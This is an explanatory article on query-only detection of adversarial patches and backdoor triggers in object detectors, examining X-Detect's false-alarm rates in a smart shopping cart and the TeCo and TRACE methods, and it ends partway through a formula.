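# Detecting adversarial attacks on object detectors with only query access, and the false alarms this causes on benign scenes

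## What the attack detector can see and what it can cost

An object detector is a model that draws a box around each object it finds in an image and names the object's class. Driver-assistance systems use object detectors to find pedestrians, security cameras use them to find people, and some shops use them to identify what customers are buying. An attacker can compute a pattern that causes the model to make mistakes. The pattern may be a faint change spread over the whole image, or an adversarial patch, which is a conspicuous printed design usually placed on the object. The patch is more practical because an attacker can use it without access to the camera or the computer that processes its images.

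An attack detector is a separate system that runs beside an object detector, called the target model, and decides whether each scene contains an attack. Some attack detectors need only query access, which means they can send images to the target model and read its outputs but have no access to its weights, activations or gradients (the derivatives used in training and in many attacks). Such an attack detector is model-agnostic, meaning that it can protect any target model without requiring that model to be redesigned or retrained. Nearly every scene it checks in daily use will be benign (free of attacks), so its mistakes will mostly be false alarms that affect people who have done nothing wrong.

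In *X-Detect*, Hofman, Giloni and colleagues (2023) built a smart shopping cart with two cameras and an object detector that identifies each product as it goes in. They added an attack detector that compares the object detector's output with independent classifications. It is meant to catch a customer who sticks a patch on an expensive bottle of wine so that the object detector labels it "milk" and the customer pays for milk.

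### What an object detector returns

An object detector returns a box and a class label for each object it finds. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) represents the box as four numbers (two coordinates for the top-left corner, a height and a width) and the label as a fifth. The detector usually also returns a confidence score between 0 and 1, so the output for an untouched bottle might be a box, "wine" and 0.93. Most models first propose many overlapping boxes for the same bottle. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the most confident box and discards those that overlap it too much. A defender who has only the final output can't see the discarded boxes.

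To score a box, evaluators compare it with one that a person has drawn around the real object. The measure is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area of overlap ÷ area of union

If a bottle fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 80 × 200 = 16,000 square pixels, the union is 24,000, and the IoU is 0.67. A box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Each real object can have at most one correct box, so a second box on the same bottle is an error. *Zephyron* (2026), a design study for a camera-carrying robot, follows this rule, as does most of the field.

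Average precision (AP) condenses all this into one number per class. Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the model finds. The evaluator ranks the boxes by confidence, works down the list, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. Suppose a test set holds four bottles of wine and the model returns five boxes labeled "wine", which in order of confidence are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, falls to 0.67 at the third box and rises to 0.75 at the fourth, where recall reaches 0.75. Recall goes no higher because the model misses the fourth bottle. Evaluators usually assign each level of recall the best precision at that level or beyond, so the AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The mean over all classes gives a figure for the whole model, which many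 papers also call AP.

An AP score depends on the IoU threshold. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents off beaches, reports both common versions, AP50, which uses a threshold of 0.5, and a stricter average over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The misplaced box above passes only four of those ten. AP is computed over the whole ranked list, without a confidence cut-off, but a cart in a shop needs one to decide which boxes to act on.

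### How an attack changes the answer

A hiding attack removes the bottle's box or pushes its confidence below the cut-off, which has the same effect for the shop. An altering attack leaves the box roughly where it was but changes the label, for example from wine to milk. An appearing attack produces a box where there is no object. Nguyen and colleagues call these vanishing, miscategorisation and fabrication attacks. Hofman and colleagues call them disappearance, creation and illusion attacks, so their "creation" attack is the altering one, although the word suggests an appearing attack.

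The four-bottle example shows how each attack changes the AP. If a patch hides the second bottle on the list, the AP for wine falls from 0.69 to 0.42. If the patch makes the model label that bottle as milk, the AP for wine falls by the same amount, and the milk class gains a wrong box with high confidence. If a patch instead makes the model detect a fifth bottle that isn't there, with the highest confidence on the list, the AP for wine drops to 0.48, even though the model still finds the same three real bottles.

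The three cases pose quite different problems for the attack detector. After an altering attack, it can look for a mismatch between a box's label and its contents. But a successful hiding attack may leave no box, so a method that starts from the target model's boxes has nothing to check.

### Levels of access

The most demanding attack detectors need access to the target model's internals. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) adds up the outputs of the model's first convolutional layer into a single activity map. It keeps the points above each of a series of thresholds, groups them into clusters, and trains a small classifier on how the clusters change as the threshold rises. Patches tend to produce dense local clumps of strong activity, which thin out differently from the activity of a clean image. SpaNN was at least 86.13% accurate on object detection, however many patches the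 image held. But it needs the activations, which a company that rents its object detector from an online provider usually cannot get.

At the next level of access down, the defender sends queries and reads boxes, labels and confidence scores. Suppose a slight blur lowers the score of an unattacked bottle from 0.93 to 0.91, but lowers the score of an attacked bottle, mislabeled "milk", from 0.88 to 0.45. The larger drop is evidence of an attack, even though neither label has changed. If the defender sees only the final labels, both bottles look stable. The defender then has to alter the image more strongly, or send more queries, until a label changes, and stronger alterations also change the detector's output for unattacked bottles.

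At the lowest level of access, the attack detector sees only the image and never consults the target model, as when a separately trained network finds patches and erases them. This kind of detector is the easiest to attach to a new model, but it cannot determine whether a suspicious pattern had any effect. A garish label on a bottle that the cart identified correctly may therefore look as suspicious as a working patch.

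Papers use "black-box" both for attack detectors that work without the target model's internals and for attacks whose patches are made with only query access. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the second kind. The attack program receives only boxes, classes and confidence scores. It picks a promising spot for a small patch, tries random changes to the pixels, adjusts the pixels in the direction of the changes that lowered the object's confidence, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. An attack counted as successful only if the confidence fell by at least 0.25 and ended at 0.10 or below. It succeeded on 77.5% of images against YOLOv5, 89.7% against Faster R-CNN and 59.1% against YOLOS, three object detectors with different designs. The attack in *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah,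 Kelly and Chockler, 2025) can remove, alter or add detections using only boxes and labels, without confidence scores.

The attacker's knowledge is independent of the defender's. In one test, Hofman and colleagues gave the attacker the target model's weights while their attack detector still had only query access. Their paper uses "model-agnostic" both to describe an advantage of the defence and to name a test in which the attacker knows nothing about the target model.

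### Detection rate and false-alarm rate

Two rates describe how well an attack detector separates attacked scenes from benign ones. The counts below are invented examples for a test with 200 attacked scenes and 1,000 benign ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked scenes | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign scenes | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, which papers call the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacked scenes that raise an alert, here 180 ÷ 200 = 90%. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of benign scenes that raise an alert, here 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%. Some papers give the complements instead, here a false-negative rate of 10% and a true-negative rate of 99%.

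Both rates depend on what a study counts. A "scene" may be a single image or a whole video; Hofman and colleagues recorded 1,700 attacked videos and used the same number of benign ones. They kept only the attacks that fooled the target model, which were 80% of attacks when the attacker knew the model completely and 28% when the attacker knew nothing about it. Their detection rates therefore cover only successful attacks. This is reasonable for a shop, which loses no money on a failed patch, but it makes their rates hard to compare with those of a study that counts every patch.

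A "false positive" can also mean a wrong box from the target model, as it does in ordinary work on object detection. An example is a box labelled as a carton of milk where there is only a shadow. Nguyen and colleagues define a false-positive rate for boxes and treat a rise in it as a sign that an attack has worked. Calculating that rate requires a count of true negatives. *HAVT-IVD* (2025), a study of idling vehicles on surveillance video, gives the more common view that object detection has none, because nobody can list all the places where the model rightly drew no box. An attack detector gives one verdict per scene, so its true negatives can be counted. The two kinds of error can occur separately. The cart may report milk in a shadow without triggering the attack detector, and the attack detector may raise an alert over a bottle that the cart identified correctly. A paper that reports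 a low false-positive rate therefore has to make clear whether it counted alerts or boxes.

### What a defence costs on benign scenes

The most visible harm is the false alert. In the shop, this means an honest customer has to answer the staff's questions about a bottle of wine.

A defence can also do harm by altering the image before the target model processes it. If it smooths or masks a harmless region, the model's boxes can get worse without any alert. Clean AP measures this harm. It is the target model's average precision on benign scenes with the defence switched on. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports clean AP for a range of defences on Faster R-CNN. On Inria, a set of photographs of people, the undefended model had a clean AP50 of 96.2. This fell to 95.9 with LGS, which lightly smooths busy regions, to 92.3 with Jedi, which masks regions of unusually dense and irregular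 detail, and to 69.1 with UDF, which surrounds each image with a specially trained frame. On a second set, of computer-rendered people, Jedi instead raised clean AP50 from 86.4 to 88.1.

Third, an attack detector can add delay, often because it makes extra queries. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) timed nine patch defences, which took from 44 milliseconds per image (SAC) to about 30 seconds (PAD). According to Nguyen and colleagues, traffic monitoring needs at least ten frames per second, which leaves 100 milliseconds per frame for all processing. SAC would use nearly half of that, and PAD would take about 300 times the limit. A method that sends five altered copies of each scene to the target model needs six runs per scene instead of one. These can run in parallel if the hardware allows, but a vendor that charges by the query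 will charge for all six.

An attack detector that only raises alerts does not change clean AP, whatever its false-alarm rate. It may blur or crop copies of the image for its own checks, but the target model's output for the original image is passed on unchanged. Unchanged clean AP is therefore no evidence that such a detector raises few false alarms. Those false alarms can still cause errors if the system acts on them automatically. If the cart refuses every product that triggers an alert, a false-alarm rate of 2% means that it refuses one benign product in fifty, even when all the target model's boxes are correct.

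Adversarial training, by contrast, trains the target model itself on attacked images with correct labels. This changes the model's weights and therefore its outputs on every image, including benign ones. Yu, Chen and Gan (2023), in *Adversarial Amendment is the Only Force Capable of Transforming an Enemy into a Friend*, measured the effect on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. Adversarial training reduced Faster R-CNN's clean AP of 37.0 by 1.3 to 3.2 points and YOLOv5's clean AP of 48.6 by 2.2 to 5.3 points. For each type of attack, the losses grew with attack strength. They attribute the losses to a difference in distribution between attacked and benign images, which makes the boundary between classes less precise when one model has to fit both.

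Later work has found a smaller loss of clean accuracy. Adversarial training by Li and colleagues lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP50 from 96.2 to 95.4 on Inria but raised it from 86.4 to 92.5 on the rendered images. An earlier adversarial training method also scored 92.5 on the rendered images, so the gain is not specific to Li and colleagues' method. They list a slight loss of clean accuracy as a limitation and leave open whether robustness to physical attacks requires any loss.

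Measuring any of these losses requires the undefended model's score. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that much of the work on adversarial training for image classifiers omits this score. Papers usually report only the hardened classifier's accuracy on clean and attacked images, so a reader who learns that it gets 84% of clean images right cannot tell whether the hardening lowered that accuracy by two points or ten.

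## Comparing the model's answer with independent classifications

Hofman and colleagues built X-Detect, the attack detector in their shopping cart, to find mismatches between a product and its label caused by an altering attack. X-Detect classifies the product in two other ways and raises an alert if the result differs from the target model's label. They released a preprint in 2023, and the journal *Machine Learning* published a version with further tests in 2024.

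The comparison is useful only if the patch doesn't also fool the second classification. To make a patch, an attacker runs a pattern through a model and repeatedly adjusts the pattern's colours to push the output towards a chosen label, such as "milk". The finished pattern is fitted to that model's task and to the way its input images are processed. Hofman and colleagues assume that changing either will weaken the patch, so X-Detect has two branches. The object extraction branch replaces object detection with image classification. The scene processing branch keeps the target model but alters the image before the model receives it.

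Their own attack results partly support this premise. They computed every patch against a single Faster R-CNN model and then tried the patches on other models. In the shopping cart, the patches fooled the original model in 80% of videos and copies of it trained from different random starting points in 74%. The success rate fell by more than half when the design changed, to 33% for other versions of Faster R-CNN and 28% for models of other designs.

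*Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (Na, Lee et al., 2025) cites an earlier finding that patches made for image classifiers do not work on object detectors, because the attacker has to mislead an object detector about the box as well as the class. X-Detect depends on the reverse, that patches made for object detectors do not work on classifiers. This doesn't follow from the finding, since a patch that has already beaten the harder task might well carry over to the easier one. The risk is smaller for X-Detect's classifier than for most, because it compares images by a hand-designed method and has no trained weights for a patch to exploit.

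### Matching the product to stored pictures

The object extraction branch first uses a segmentation model to outline the main object pixel by pixel, cut it out and discard the background. If the patch is on the bottle, it stays in the cut-out. Hofman and colleagues reason that an altering attack changes an object's class but not its outline, so the model should still cut the bottle out along its edge.

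X-Detect then uses SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a matching method from 2004, to compare the cut-out with stored pictures called prototypes. SIFT blurs an image by varying amounts, looks for points that stand out, such as the corner of a printed letter, and describes each one by how the brightness changes around it. Two photographs of the same bottle share many of these key points even when the bottle is turned or further away. Each product has ten prototypes with the background removed, so a shop with 20 products needs 200 comparisons per cut-out. The seven prototypes that share the most key points with the cut-out then vote on its class.

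The paper writes the branch as:

OED(s) = P_KNN( max over pᵢ ∈ P of |SIFT(OE(s), pᵢ)| )

Here s is the scene, OE(s) is the cut-out, P is the set of prototypes, and |SIFT(OE(s), pᵢ)| is the number of key points that the cut-out shares with prototype pᵢ. P_KNN is the vote among the nearest neighbours, and OED stands for "object extraction detector", the paper's name for the branch.

For example, a patch on a bottle of wine might make the target model return "milk" with a confidence of 0.88. The seven best-matching prototypes might be five pictures of the wine (64, 57, 52, 45 and 38 shared key points), one of a carton of juice (41) and one of the milk (36). The patch hides part of the wine's label and adds key points of its own, but few of those match any prototype, and the visible letters still match the wine. Wine gets five of the seven votes, which disagrees with the target model's label,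 so this branch raises an alert.

The paper describes the last step in two ways. In one passage, the seven neighbours vote. In another, the branch takes the class of the single prototype with the most matches, which is also the more natural reading of the maximum in the formula. Both rules classify the bottle in the example as wine, but they would differ if one picture of the juice shared 70 key points with the bottle, in which case the vote would be safer.

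### Querying the target model with altered copies

The scene processing branch makes altered copies of the whole image and sends each one to the target model. Hofman and colleagues used blurring, sharpening, random noise, darkening and arbitrary style transfer. Style transfer normally repaints one picture in the colours and textures of another. They supplied the same picture for both roles, which changes it only slightly. The branch then adds up the target model's confidence for each class over all the copies and takes the class with the highest total:

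SPD(s) = Arg over m ∈ SM of F(m(s))

SM is the set of alterations, m(s) is the scene after alteration m, and F is the target model. Arg adds up the confidence in each class over all the altered scenes and chooses the class with the largest sum. In more usual notation, the branch returns argmax_c Σ_{m∈SM} p_c(m(s)), where p_c is the confidence in class c. SPD stands for "scene processing detector".

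These are invented outputs for the same bottle:

| Copy | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred | wine | 0.61 |
| Sharpened | milk | 0.74 |
| With noise | wine | 0.70 |
| Darkened | milk | 0.66 |
| Style transfer | wine | 0.58 |

Wine totals 1.89 and milk 1.40, so the branch returns wine and raises an alert. The totals matter more than the number of labels that change. If the three copies labelled "wine" had scored only 0.45 each, wine would have totalled 1.35, and the branch would have returned milk and raised no alert, even though most of the labels had changed.

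An alteration can also change the label of a bottle with no patch on it. Suppose the target model labels a bottle "wine" with a confidence of 0.93 in the original image, but "juice" once the image is blurry enough. The blur then pushes the total towards a false alarm on every such bottle. Hofman and colleagues therefore treat any technique that harms the target model's performance on benign scenes as unusable, and they chose the alterations by trying them on such scenes. This limits how strongly the branch can alter an image, because heavier blur and noise disrupt more patches but also cause more ordinary packaging to be mislabelled. They set the blur to 6 for everyday photographs and 12 for the cart.

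X-Detect is model-agnostic, but someone still has to use images from the deployment site to find alterations that the target model tolerates.

The two branches also differ in running time. The segmentation model can run at the same time as the target model, so object extraction adds only the matching time. Scene processing runs the target model once more for every alteration, five extra runs in this case. In the cart, X-Detect was worse than the two rival methods only in running time, which the paper reports as about 0.4 seconds per video.

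### From two classifications to one alert

A shop can use either branch alone or combine them. Hofman and colleagues tested two combinations. One, which they call "majority voting", adds the probabilities that the two branches give each class and compares the top class with the target model's label. "Summed ensemble" is a clearer name. Suppose an honest customer puts in a bottle of wine at an awkward angle, and the target model labels it correctly. Four of the seven nearest prototypes are juice and three are wine, so object extraction alone would raise a false alarm. If the vote shares serve as probabilities, juice has 0.57 and wine 0.43. Scene processing returns wine for every copy, which adds 1.00 to wine. The total for wine is then 1.43, so the top class matches the target model's label and no alarm is raised.

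The two-stage ensemble runs scene processing on every scene, and object extraction only on those that scene processing flags as suspicious. A customer is therefore stopped only if both branches disagree with the target model.

Each alert comes with pictures that staff can check, which is meant to keep the shop from accusing an honest customer. Object extraction produces lines that join the key points on the bottle to those on the closest prototype, and scene processing produces the altered copies with their labels. As support, the paper gives examples of these pictures, including one that shows a product in both its benign and its attacked state.

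### Fruit and pizza from COCO

The first experiment was entirely digital. Hofman and colleagues used 100 COCO photographs to compute two patches with DPatch, an early method for attacking object detectors. One patch was meant to make the target model return "banana" and the other "apple". They pasted the patches, each 120 pixels square, onto another 100 photographs of bananas, apples, oranges and pizzas, but never put the banana patch on a banana or the apple patch on an apple. The test set consisted of the 100 benign originals and their 100 attacked copies.

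The patches fooled the model they were computed on in 95% of images and other versions of Faster R-CNN in 35%. They fooled models of other designs in 52% of images according to the preprint and 38% according to the journal version. The preprint tested Cascade R-CNN and Grid R-CNN models in that group, and the journal version added YOLOv8, a newer object detector. If both figures are plain averages, the patches fooled YOLOv8 in only about 10% of images.

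Object extraction had the highest detection rate in this experiment. The two-stage ensemble had the highest overall accuracy and tied for the lowest false-alarm rate with SAC (Segment and Complete), one of the two rival methods. However, the test was small. At a success rate of 35%, only about 35 attacked images per model were left to score, so each missed patch lowered the detection rate by almost three points.

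### Seventeen patches in a shopping cart

For the cart, Hofman and colleagues collected the Superstore dataset of 2,200 images of 20 supermarket products and trained their target models on 1,600 of the images. They computed 17 patches with DPatch and a related method by Lee and Kolter, printed them in several sizes and used the smallest that fooled the target model. Then they stuck the patches on expensive products and recorded 1,700 videos of these products going into the cart, as well as 1,700 benign videos.

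They repeated the test for four levels of attacker knowledge, each with its own target models. A white-box attacker knows the target model completely, a gray-box attacker knows its design but not its weights, a model-specific attacker knows only the type of algorithm, and a model-agnostic attacker knows nothing about the model. The table gives the preprint's detection rate followed by its false-alarm rate, both in percent.

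| Attacker's knowledge | Object extraction | Scene processing | Summed ensemble | Two-stage ensemble | SAC | Ad-YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 98 / 30 | 89 / 7 | 92 / 0 | 88 / 0 | 40 / 32 | 13 / 0 |
| Gray-box | 98 / 30 | 78 / 7 | 88 / 0 | 78 / 0 | 37 / 38 | 11 / 0 |
| Model-specific | 94 / 30 | 74 / 7 | 85 / 0 | 76 / 0 | 39 / 32 | 13 / 0 |
| Model-agnostic | 95 / 31 | 77 / 7 | 85 / 4 | 75 / 2 | 45 / 42 | 10 / 10 |

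Object extraction alone catches nearly every successful patch but also flags almost a third of benign products, so an honest customer with 20 products would set off about six false alarms. Scene processing raises far fewer false alarms but misses up to a quarter of the successful patches. Both ensembles remove most of the false alarms, and the summed one also keeps a detection rate of at least 85%.

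Hofman and colleagues suggest the two-stage ensemble for companies that prioritize customer experience, and object extraction or the summed ensemble for those that prioritize revenue. But their figures make object extraction hard to recommend to anyone. Against a white-box attacker, it catches six more patches per hundred than the summed ensemble but raises 30 false alarms per hundred benign products.

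The results contain two small inconsistencies, which don't disturb the general pattern. The two-stage ensemble can raise an alert only on scenes where scene processing has already raised one, so it cannot have a higher detection rate than scene processing on the same videos, yet the model-specific row gives it 76% against 74%. The text also describes the two-stage ensemble as the most accurate in the cart, but the summed ensemble leads in all four rows of the table, for example by 96% to 94% against a white-box attacker.

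X-Detect raises no alarm when a patch fails to fool the target model, so the shop never learns of the attempt. The detection rates exclude these failures, so the share of all attempts that end in theft is lower than the missed-patch rate. Of 100 white-box attempts, 80 fool the target model, and the summed ensemble misses 8% of those, so about six succeed. Of 100 attempts by an attacker who knows nothing about the model, 28 fool it, and the ensemble misses 15% of those, so about four succeed. The less informed attacker does worse overall, even though X-Detect misses a larger share of the patches that fool the model. Hofman and colleagues attribute the higher miss rate to selection, since a patch must be unusually robust to fool an unfamiliar model.

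The X-Detect paper also expects the system to expose repeat thieves quickly, because each theft is another chance to catch them. If detections were independent, a detection rate of 75% would catch at least one of three thefts 98% of the time. But the same arithmetic applies to honest customers. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per product, a customer with 20 products has a 33% chance of at least one false alert, and at 4% the chance is 56%. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a bottle that triggers a false alert once will probably do so again.

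### The claim of no false alarms

Hofman and colleagues claim in the abstracts of both the preprint and the journal version that X-Detect beats other methods in all attack scenarios "while maintaining a 0% FPR". Their table supports this for the two ensembles in the first three rows, though a count of zero in a limited number of videos is only limited evidence. The claim does not hold in the model-agnostic row, where the summed ensemble has a false-alarm rate of 4% and the two-stage ensemble 2%, and it does not hold for either branch alone in any row.

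Benign videos have no attacker, but their false-alarm rate still varies with the attacker's assumed knowledge because the rows don't all use the same target models. The first three rows use Faster R-CNN, while the model-agnostic row uses Cascade R-CNN, Cascade RPN and YOLOv3. The false alarms in that row therefore give some indication of how well X-Detect works with other object detectors. Since X-Detect is supposed to work with any detector, this is the most informative row in the table, and it is the one that contradicts the abstract.

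The journal version has further evidence of the same kind. With YOLOv8 as the target model, Hofman and colleagues measured false alarms on the COCO photographs and then on 1,648 images from PASCAL VOC, an older collection of everyday photographs:

| YOLOv8 as target model | Object extraction | Scene processing | Summed ensemble | Two-stage ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs | 15% | 25% | 15% | 6% |
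| PASCAL VOC, 1,648 images | 5.7% | 32% | 5.1% | 2.6% |

On PASCAL VOC, the two-stage ensemble's 2.6% amounts to about 43 false alarms, and the summed ensemble's 5.1% to about 84. The X-Detect paper presents these results as further proof that its method avoids false alarms. They show a low rate for the two-stage ensemble on a much larger set of images than the original 100, but they also make a 0% rate look even less achievable.

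The branch that raises more false alarms also differs between the two tests. In the cart videos, object extraction had a false alarm rate of about 30% and scene processing had a rate of 7%. On PASCAL VOC, scene processing's rate rises to 32% and object extraction's falls. The most likely reason for the rise is that YOLOv8 tolerates the chosen alterations less well than the cart's models did. If so, a shop that replaces its object detector has to choose the alterations again. The fall is harder to explain, because key points should match more easily between identical packages in a shop than between two different dogs or chairs. Moving hands and motion blur may have hidden many key points in the cart videos.

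A separate test in the journal version fits that guess. The test used COCO scenes obscured by increasing amounts, until YOLOv8 misclassified more than 70% of the benign ones, and scored X-Detect only on scenes that YOLOv8 still classified correctly. False alarms rose as the scenes became more obscured, to a maximum of 33%. The paper attributes this to the target model becoming less tolerant of further alterations and to SIFT finding fewer usable key points. Object extraction also caught more attacks under these conditions, but only because it raised more alerts of every kind. A dirty lens or a dim aisle could plausibly have the same effect.

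The PASCAL VOC evaluation, too, excluded images that YOLOv8 had misclassified, which lowers the false-alarm rate. If the target model mistakes an untouched bottle of wine for juice and X-Detect correctly returns wine, the disagreement triggers an alert even though there is no patch. The shop might welcome this alert, since the bill would otherwise be wrong. For a customer under suspicion, however, it is still a false alarm, and a rate measured only on correctly classified scenes does not count it.

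### How strong the rival methods were

X-Detect has a large lead in the cart, but over two methods that had been trained to recognise patches. SAC uses a separate network to find patches and erase them. Hofman and colleagues turned it into an attack detector by comparing the target model's label before and after the erasing. Ad-YOLO retrains the target model itself with "adversarial patch" as an additional class, which takes more than query access. In the journal version, Hofman and colleagues report that their Ad-YOLO models recognised 98% of patches similar to those in training. In the cart, with new patches, the detection rate was between 10% and 13%. X-Detect is not trained to recognise patches, so it does not depend on new patches resembling those seen in training.

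SAC and Ad-YOLO did better in later tests by Zheng and colleagues (2025), which used attacks that hide people from 11 object detectors. The average AP50 for people was 30.7 without a defence, 60.9 with SAC and 63.1 with Ad-YOLO, so both helped against the kind of attack they were designed for. NutNet, a defence from 2024, did best with 76.5. The benchmark includes neither X-Detect nor altering attacks, so it doesn't show whether X-Detect would also outperform the newer methods in a shop.

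### Scenes and attacks that X-Detect does not cover

X-Detect checks one main object per scene, the one Hofman and colleagues consider most likely to be under attack. This suits a cart that receives one product at a time, but if a customer drops in two together, a patch on the smaller one may go unchecked. A street camera with 30 people in view would need a different design.

Object extraction also needs prototypes for every class. A shop can add a new product with ten pictures and no training, which is convenient where the stock changes every day, but the target model must still be trained to recognise the product. If a product has no prototypes, the seven neighbours vote for some other product, so the branch disagrees with any correct label. The journal version acknowledges that collecting prototypes in advance may not always be possible.

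The most serious restriction is that every attack in the experiments had to be an altering attack aimed at a chosen class or group of classes. Under the same conditions, X-Detect also caught at least 90% of patches designed with knowledge of it. A hiding attack leaves no label to compare. In principle, object extraction could still cut out the bottle and identify it as wine, and a rule could raise an alert because the target model had returned nothing, but the experiments did not test this. Such a rule would also raise an alert whenever the target model missed a benign product.

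Hiding may be the attack a shop should expect. Na and colleagues set up a shelf with a webcam to imitate an unstaffed store, trained YOLOv5 on 21 kinds of snack and 10 kinds of fruit, and showed patches to the camera for 150 frames at a time. Hiding attacks succeeded in 69% of frames for snacks and 78% for fruit. Appearing attacks succeeded in 24% and 45%, and altering attacks in only 10% for both. To alter a label, a patch has to suppress the right class and raise the confidence of one particular wrong class from almost zero. Many of the failed altering attacks managed only the suppression, which is easier, so the detector missed the product.

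These figures are far below the 80% that Hofman and colleagues achieved against a model they knew completely. Part of the gap probably comes from how the two groups measured success. Hofman and colleagues counted an attack in the cart as successful if it produced any of a group of cheap products, and they picked a patch size that they had already seen work. Na and colleagues averaged over fixed pairs of products and target classes, including classes that hardly any patch could imitate and that an attacker would avoid. In tests on stored images, altering attacks succeeded in 59% of cases for the most vulnerable fruit class.

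In the tests, patches meant to change a product's label almost never worked without access to the target model. Patches computed on Faster R-CNN changed the labels of snacks in about 0.5% of cases when the target was YOLOv5, compared with 18% for patches computed on YOLOv5 itself. Transferred patches meant to hide the product still worked in 50% of cases, but a patch of random noise hid it in 34%.

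## Querying the model again on altered copies of the scene

X-Detect's scene processing branch, which sends five altered copies of each image to the target model, is one version of a more general procedure. The attack detector queries the target model on the original scene and on copies that are each altered in a controlled way. It then measures how the boxes, labels or confidence scores change from copy to copy, and raises an alert if the change is abnormal. Scores also change on benign scenes, so it is difficult to decide what counts as abnormal.

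*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple version of this approach, called TeCo. It looks for backdoors in image classifiers, which return one label for the whole image and no boxes. To plant a backdoor, an attacker adds doctored images to a model's training data so that the model learns to respond to a particular pattern, the trigger, but behaves normally without it. An adversarial patch, by contrast, works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

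TeCo applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. For each kind, it raises the strength until the label changes and records that strength, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of the recorded strengths. In an invented example with only five kinds, a benign image's label might change at strengths 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, which gives a score of 0.5. An image with a trigger might give 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, for a score of 2.2, because the trigger still works under some corruptions at full strength but fails under others at low strength. TeCo never uses confidence scores, but it can need 75 extra queries per image.

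TeCo had an average AUROC of 0.94 on image classifiers. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked scene gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran TeCo on three backdoored object detectors with COCO photographs, and its average AUROC was only between 0.57 and 0.60. They attribute this to TeCo changing all pixels alike, although most of a scene is background. Their own method, TRACE, changes the background and the foreground separately.

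### Blending in new backgrounds

TRACE's first measure uses the fact that object detectors rely on context. For example, a model that has mostly seen cars on roads becomes less confident about a car in the sky. Backdoor training ties one fixed pattern directly to one label, so a trigger doesn't depend on context in this way. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the model's confidence to vary with the background for a real object but stay almost constant for a trigger.

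Cutting out each object and pasting it onto new backgrounds would take a lot of computation, so TRACE blends a whole background picture faintly into the whole scene:

blended copy = (1 − α) × scene + α × background

In one demonstration, Zhang and colleagues used an α of 0.15, so each pixel kept 85% of its original value. They blended in 50 backgrounds and recorded the target model's confidence in each object. For a trigger that made the model detect a nonexistent person, the variance of the confidence was 0.008, clearly lower than for the real objects.

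Some harmless objects are just as stable. A stop sign is always red and eight-sided and looks much the same everywhere, so a model can recognise it without using its surroundings. Such objects would cause false alarms in many ordinary street scenes, so TRACE compares each detected object with a reference picture of the class that the target model has assigned to it. The comparison uses SSIM (structural similarity), which measures how well two images agree in brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. TRACE ignores any object with an SSIM above 0.1, such as a real stop sign, but keeps a coloured square that the model labels as a person, because the square doesn't resemble the reference person.

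The background variance of the scene is the smallest variance among the remaining objects:

background variance = min over objects i with SSIM(i, reference) ≤ 0.1 of Var(confidence in i over the blended copies)

Both parts of this rule can cause false alarms. SSIM compares images region by region, so a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden by a branch may match the reference picture poorly and stay in the calculation, where its stable confidence looks suspicious. Taking the minimum also makes false alarms more likely in crowded scenes. A street with 30 benign objects is more likely than a street with three to contain one whose confidence barely moves, and a single such object sets the score for the whole scene.

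### Moving a stop sign around the scene

The background measure cannot find a trigger that hides an object, because the target model returns no box for that object and so no confidence to track. For this case, Zhang and colleagues rely on the stability of stop signs. They paste a small picture of one into the scene at many positions and record how confidently the target model detects it.

In a benign scene, the model detects the stop sign almost anywhere it is placed. In a scene with a hiding trigger, its confidence is high near the edges of the image, drops sharply as the stop sign approaches the trigger, and recovers when the stop sign covers the trigger completely. Zhang and colleagues call this the "island effect" because a plot of the confidence shows a peak surrounded by a trough. Covering the trigger also switches off the backdoor, so the hidden object may reappear in the output.

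The second measure captures both signs. In simplified notation, with c(p) for the confidence in a stop sign at position p and D(p) for the model's detections on that copy, it is:

instability = ∫ ( |∇²c(p)| + [D(p + Δp) − D(p)]₊ ) dp

The Laplacian, ∇², is large where the confidence bends sharply, as it does at the edge of the trough. The second term counts detections that appear when the stop sign moves a small step Δp, but not those that disappear. This matters for benign scenes, where a stop sign pasted over a real car may well make the car's box disappear.

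Testing every position would take thousands of queries, so TRACE pastes several stop signs into each copy at random positions that don't overlap, and repeats this for a number of rounds. The foreground variance is the variance of the instability over all the sampled positions.

### The combined score and its results

A low background variance suggests a trigger that creates a false object, and a high foreground variance suggests one that hides a real object. An altering attack does both, since it removes the right detection and adds a wrong one. TRACE combines the two measures in one score:

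score = σ(foreground variance) − σ, where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

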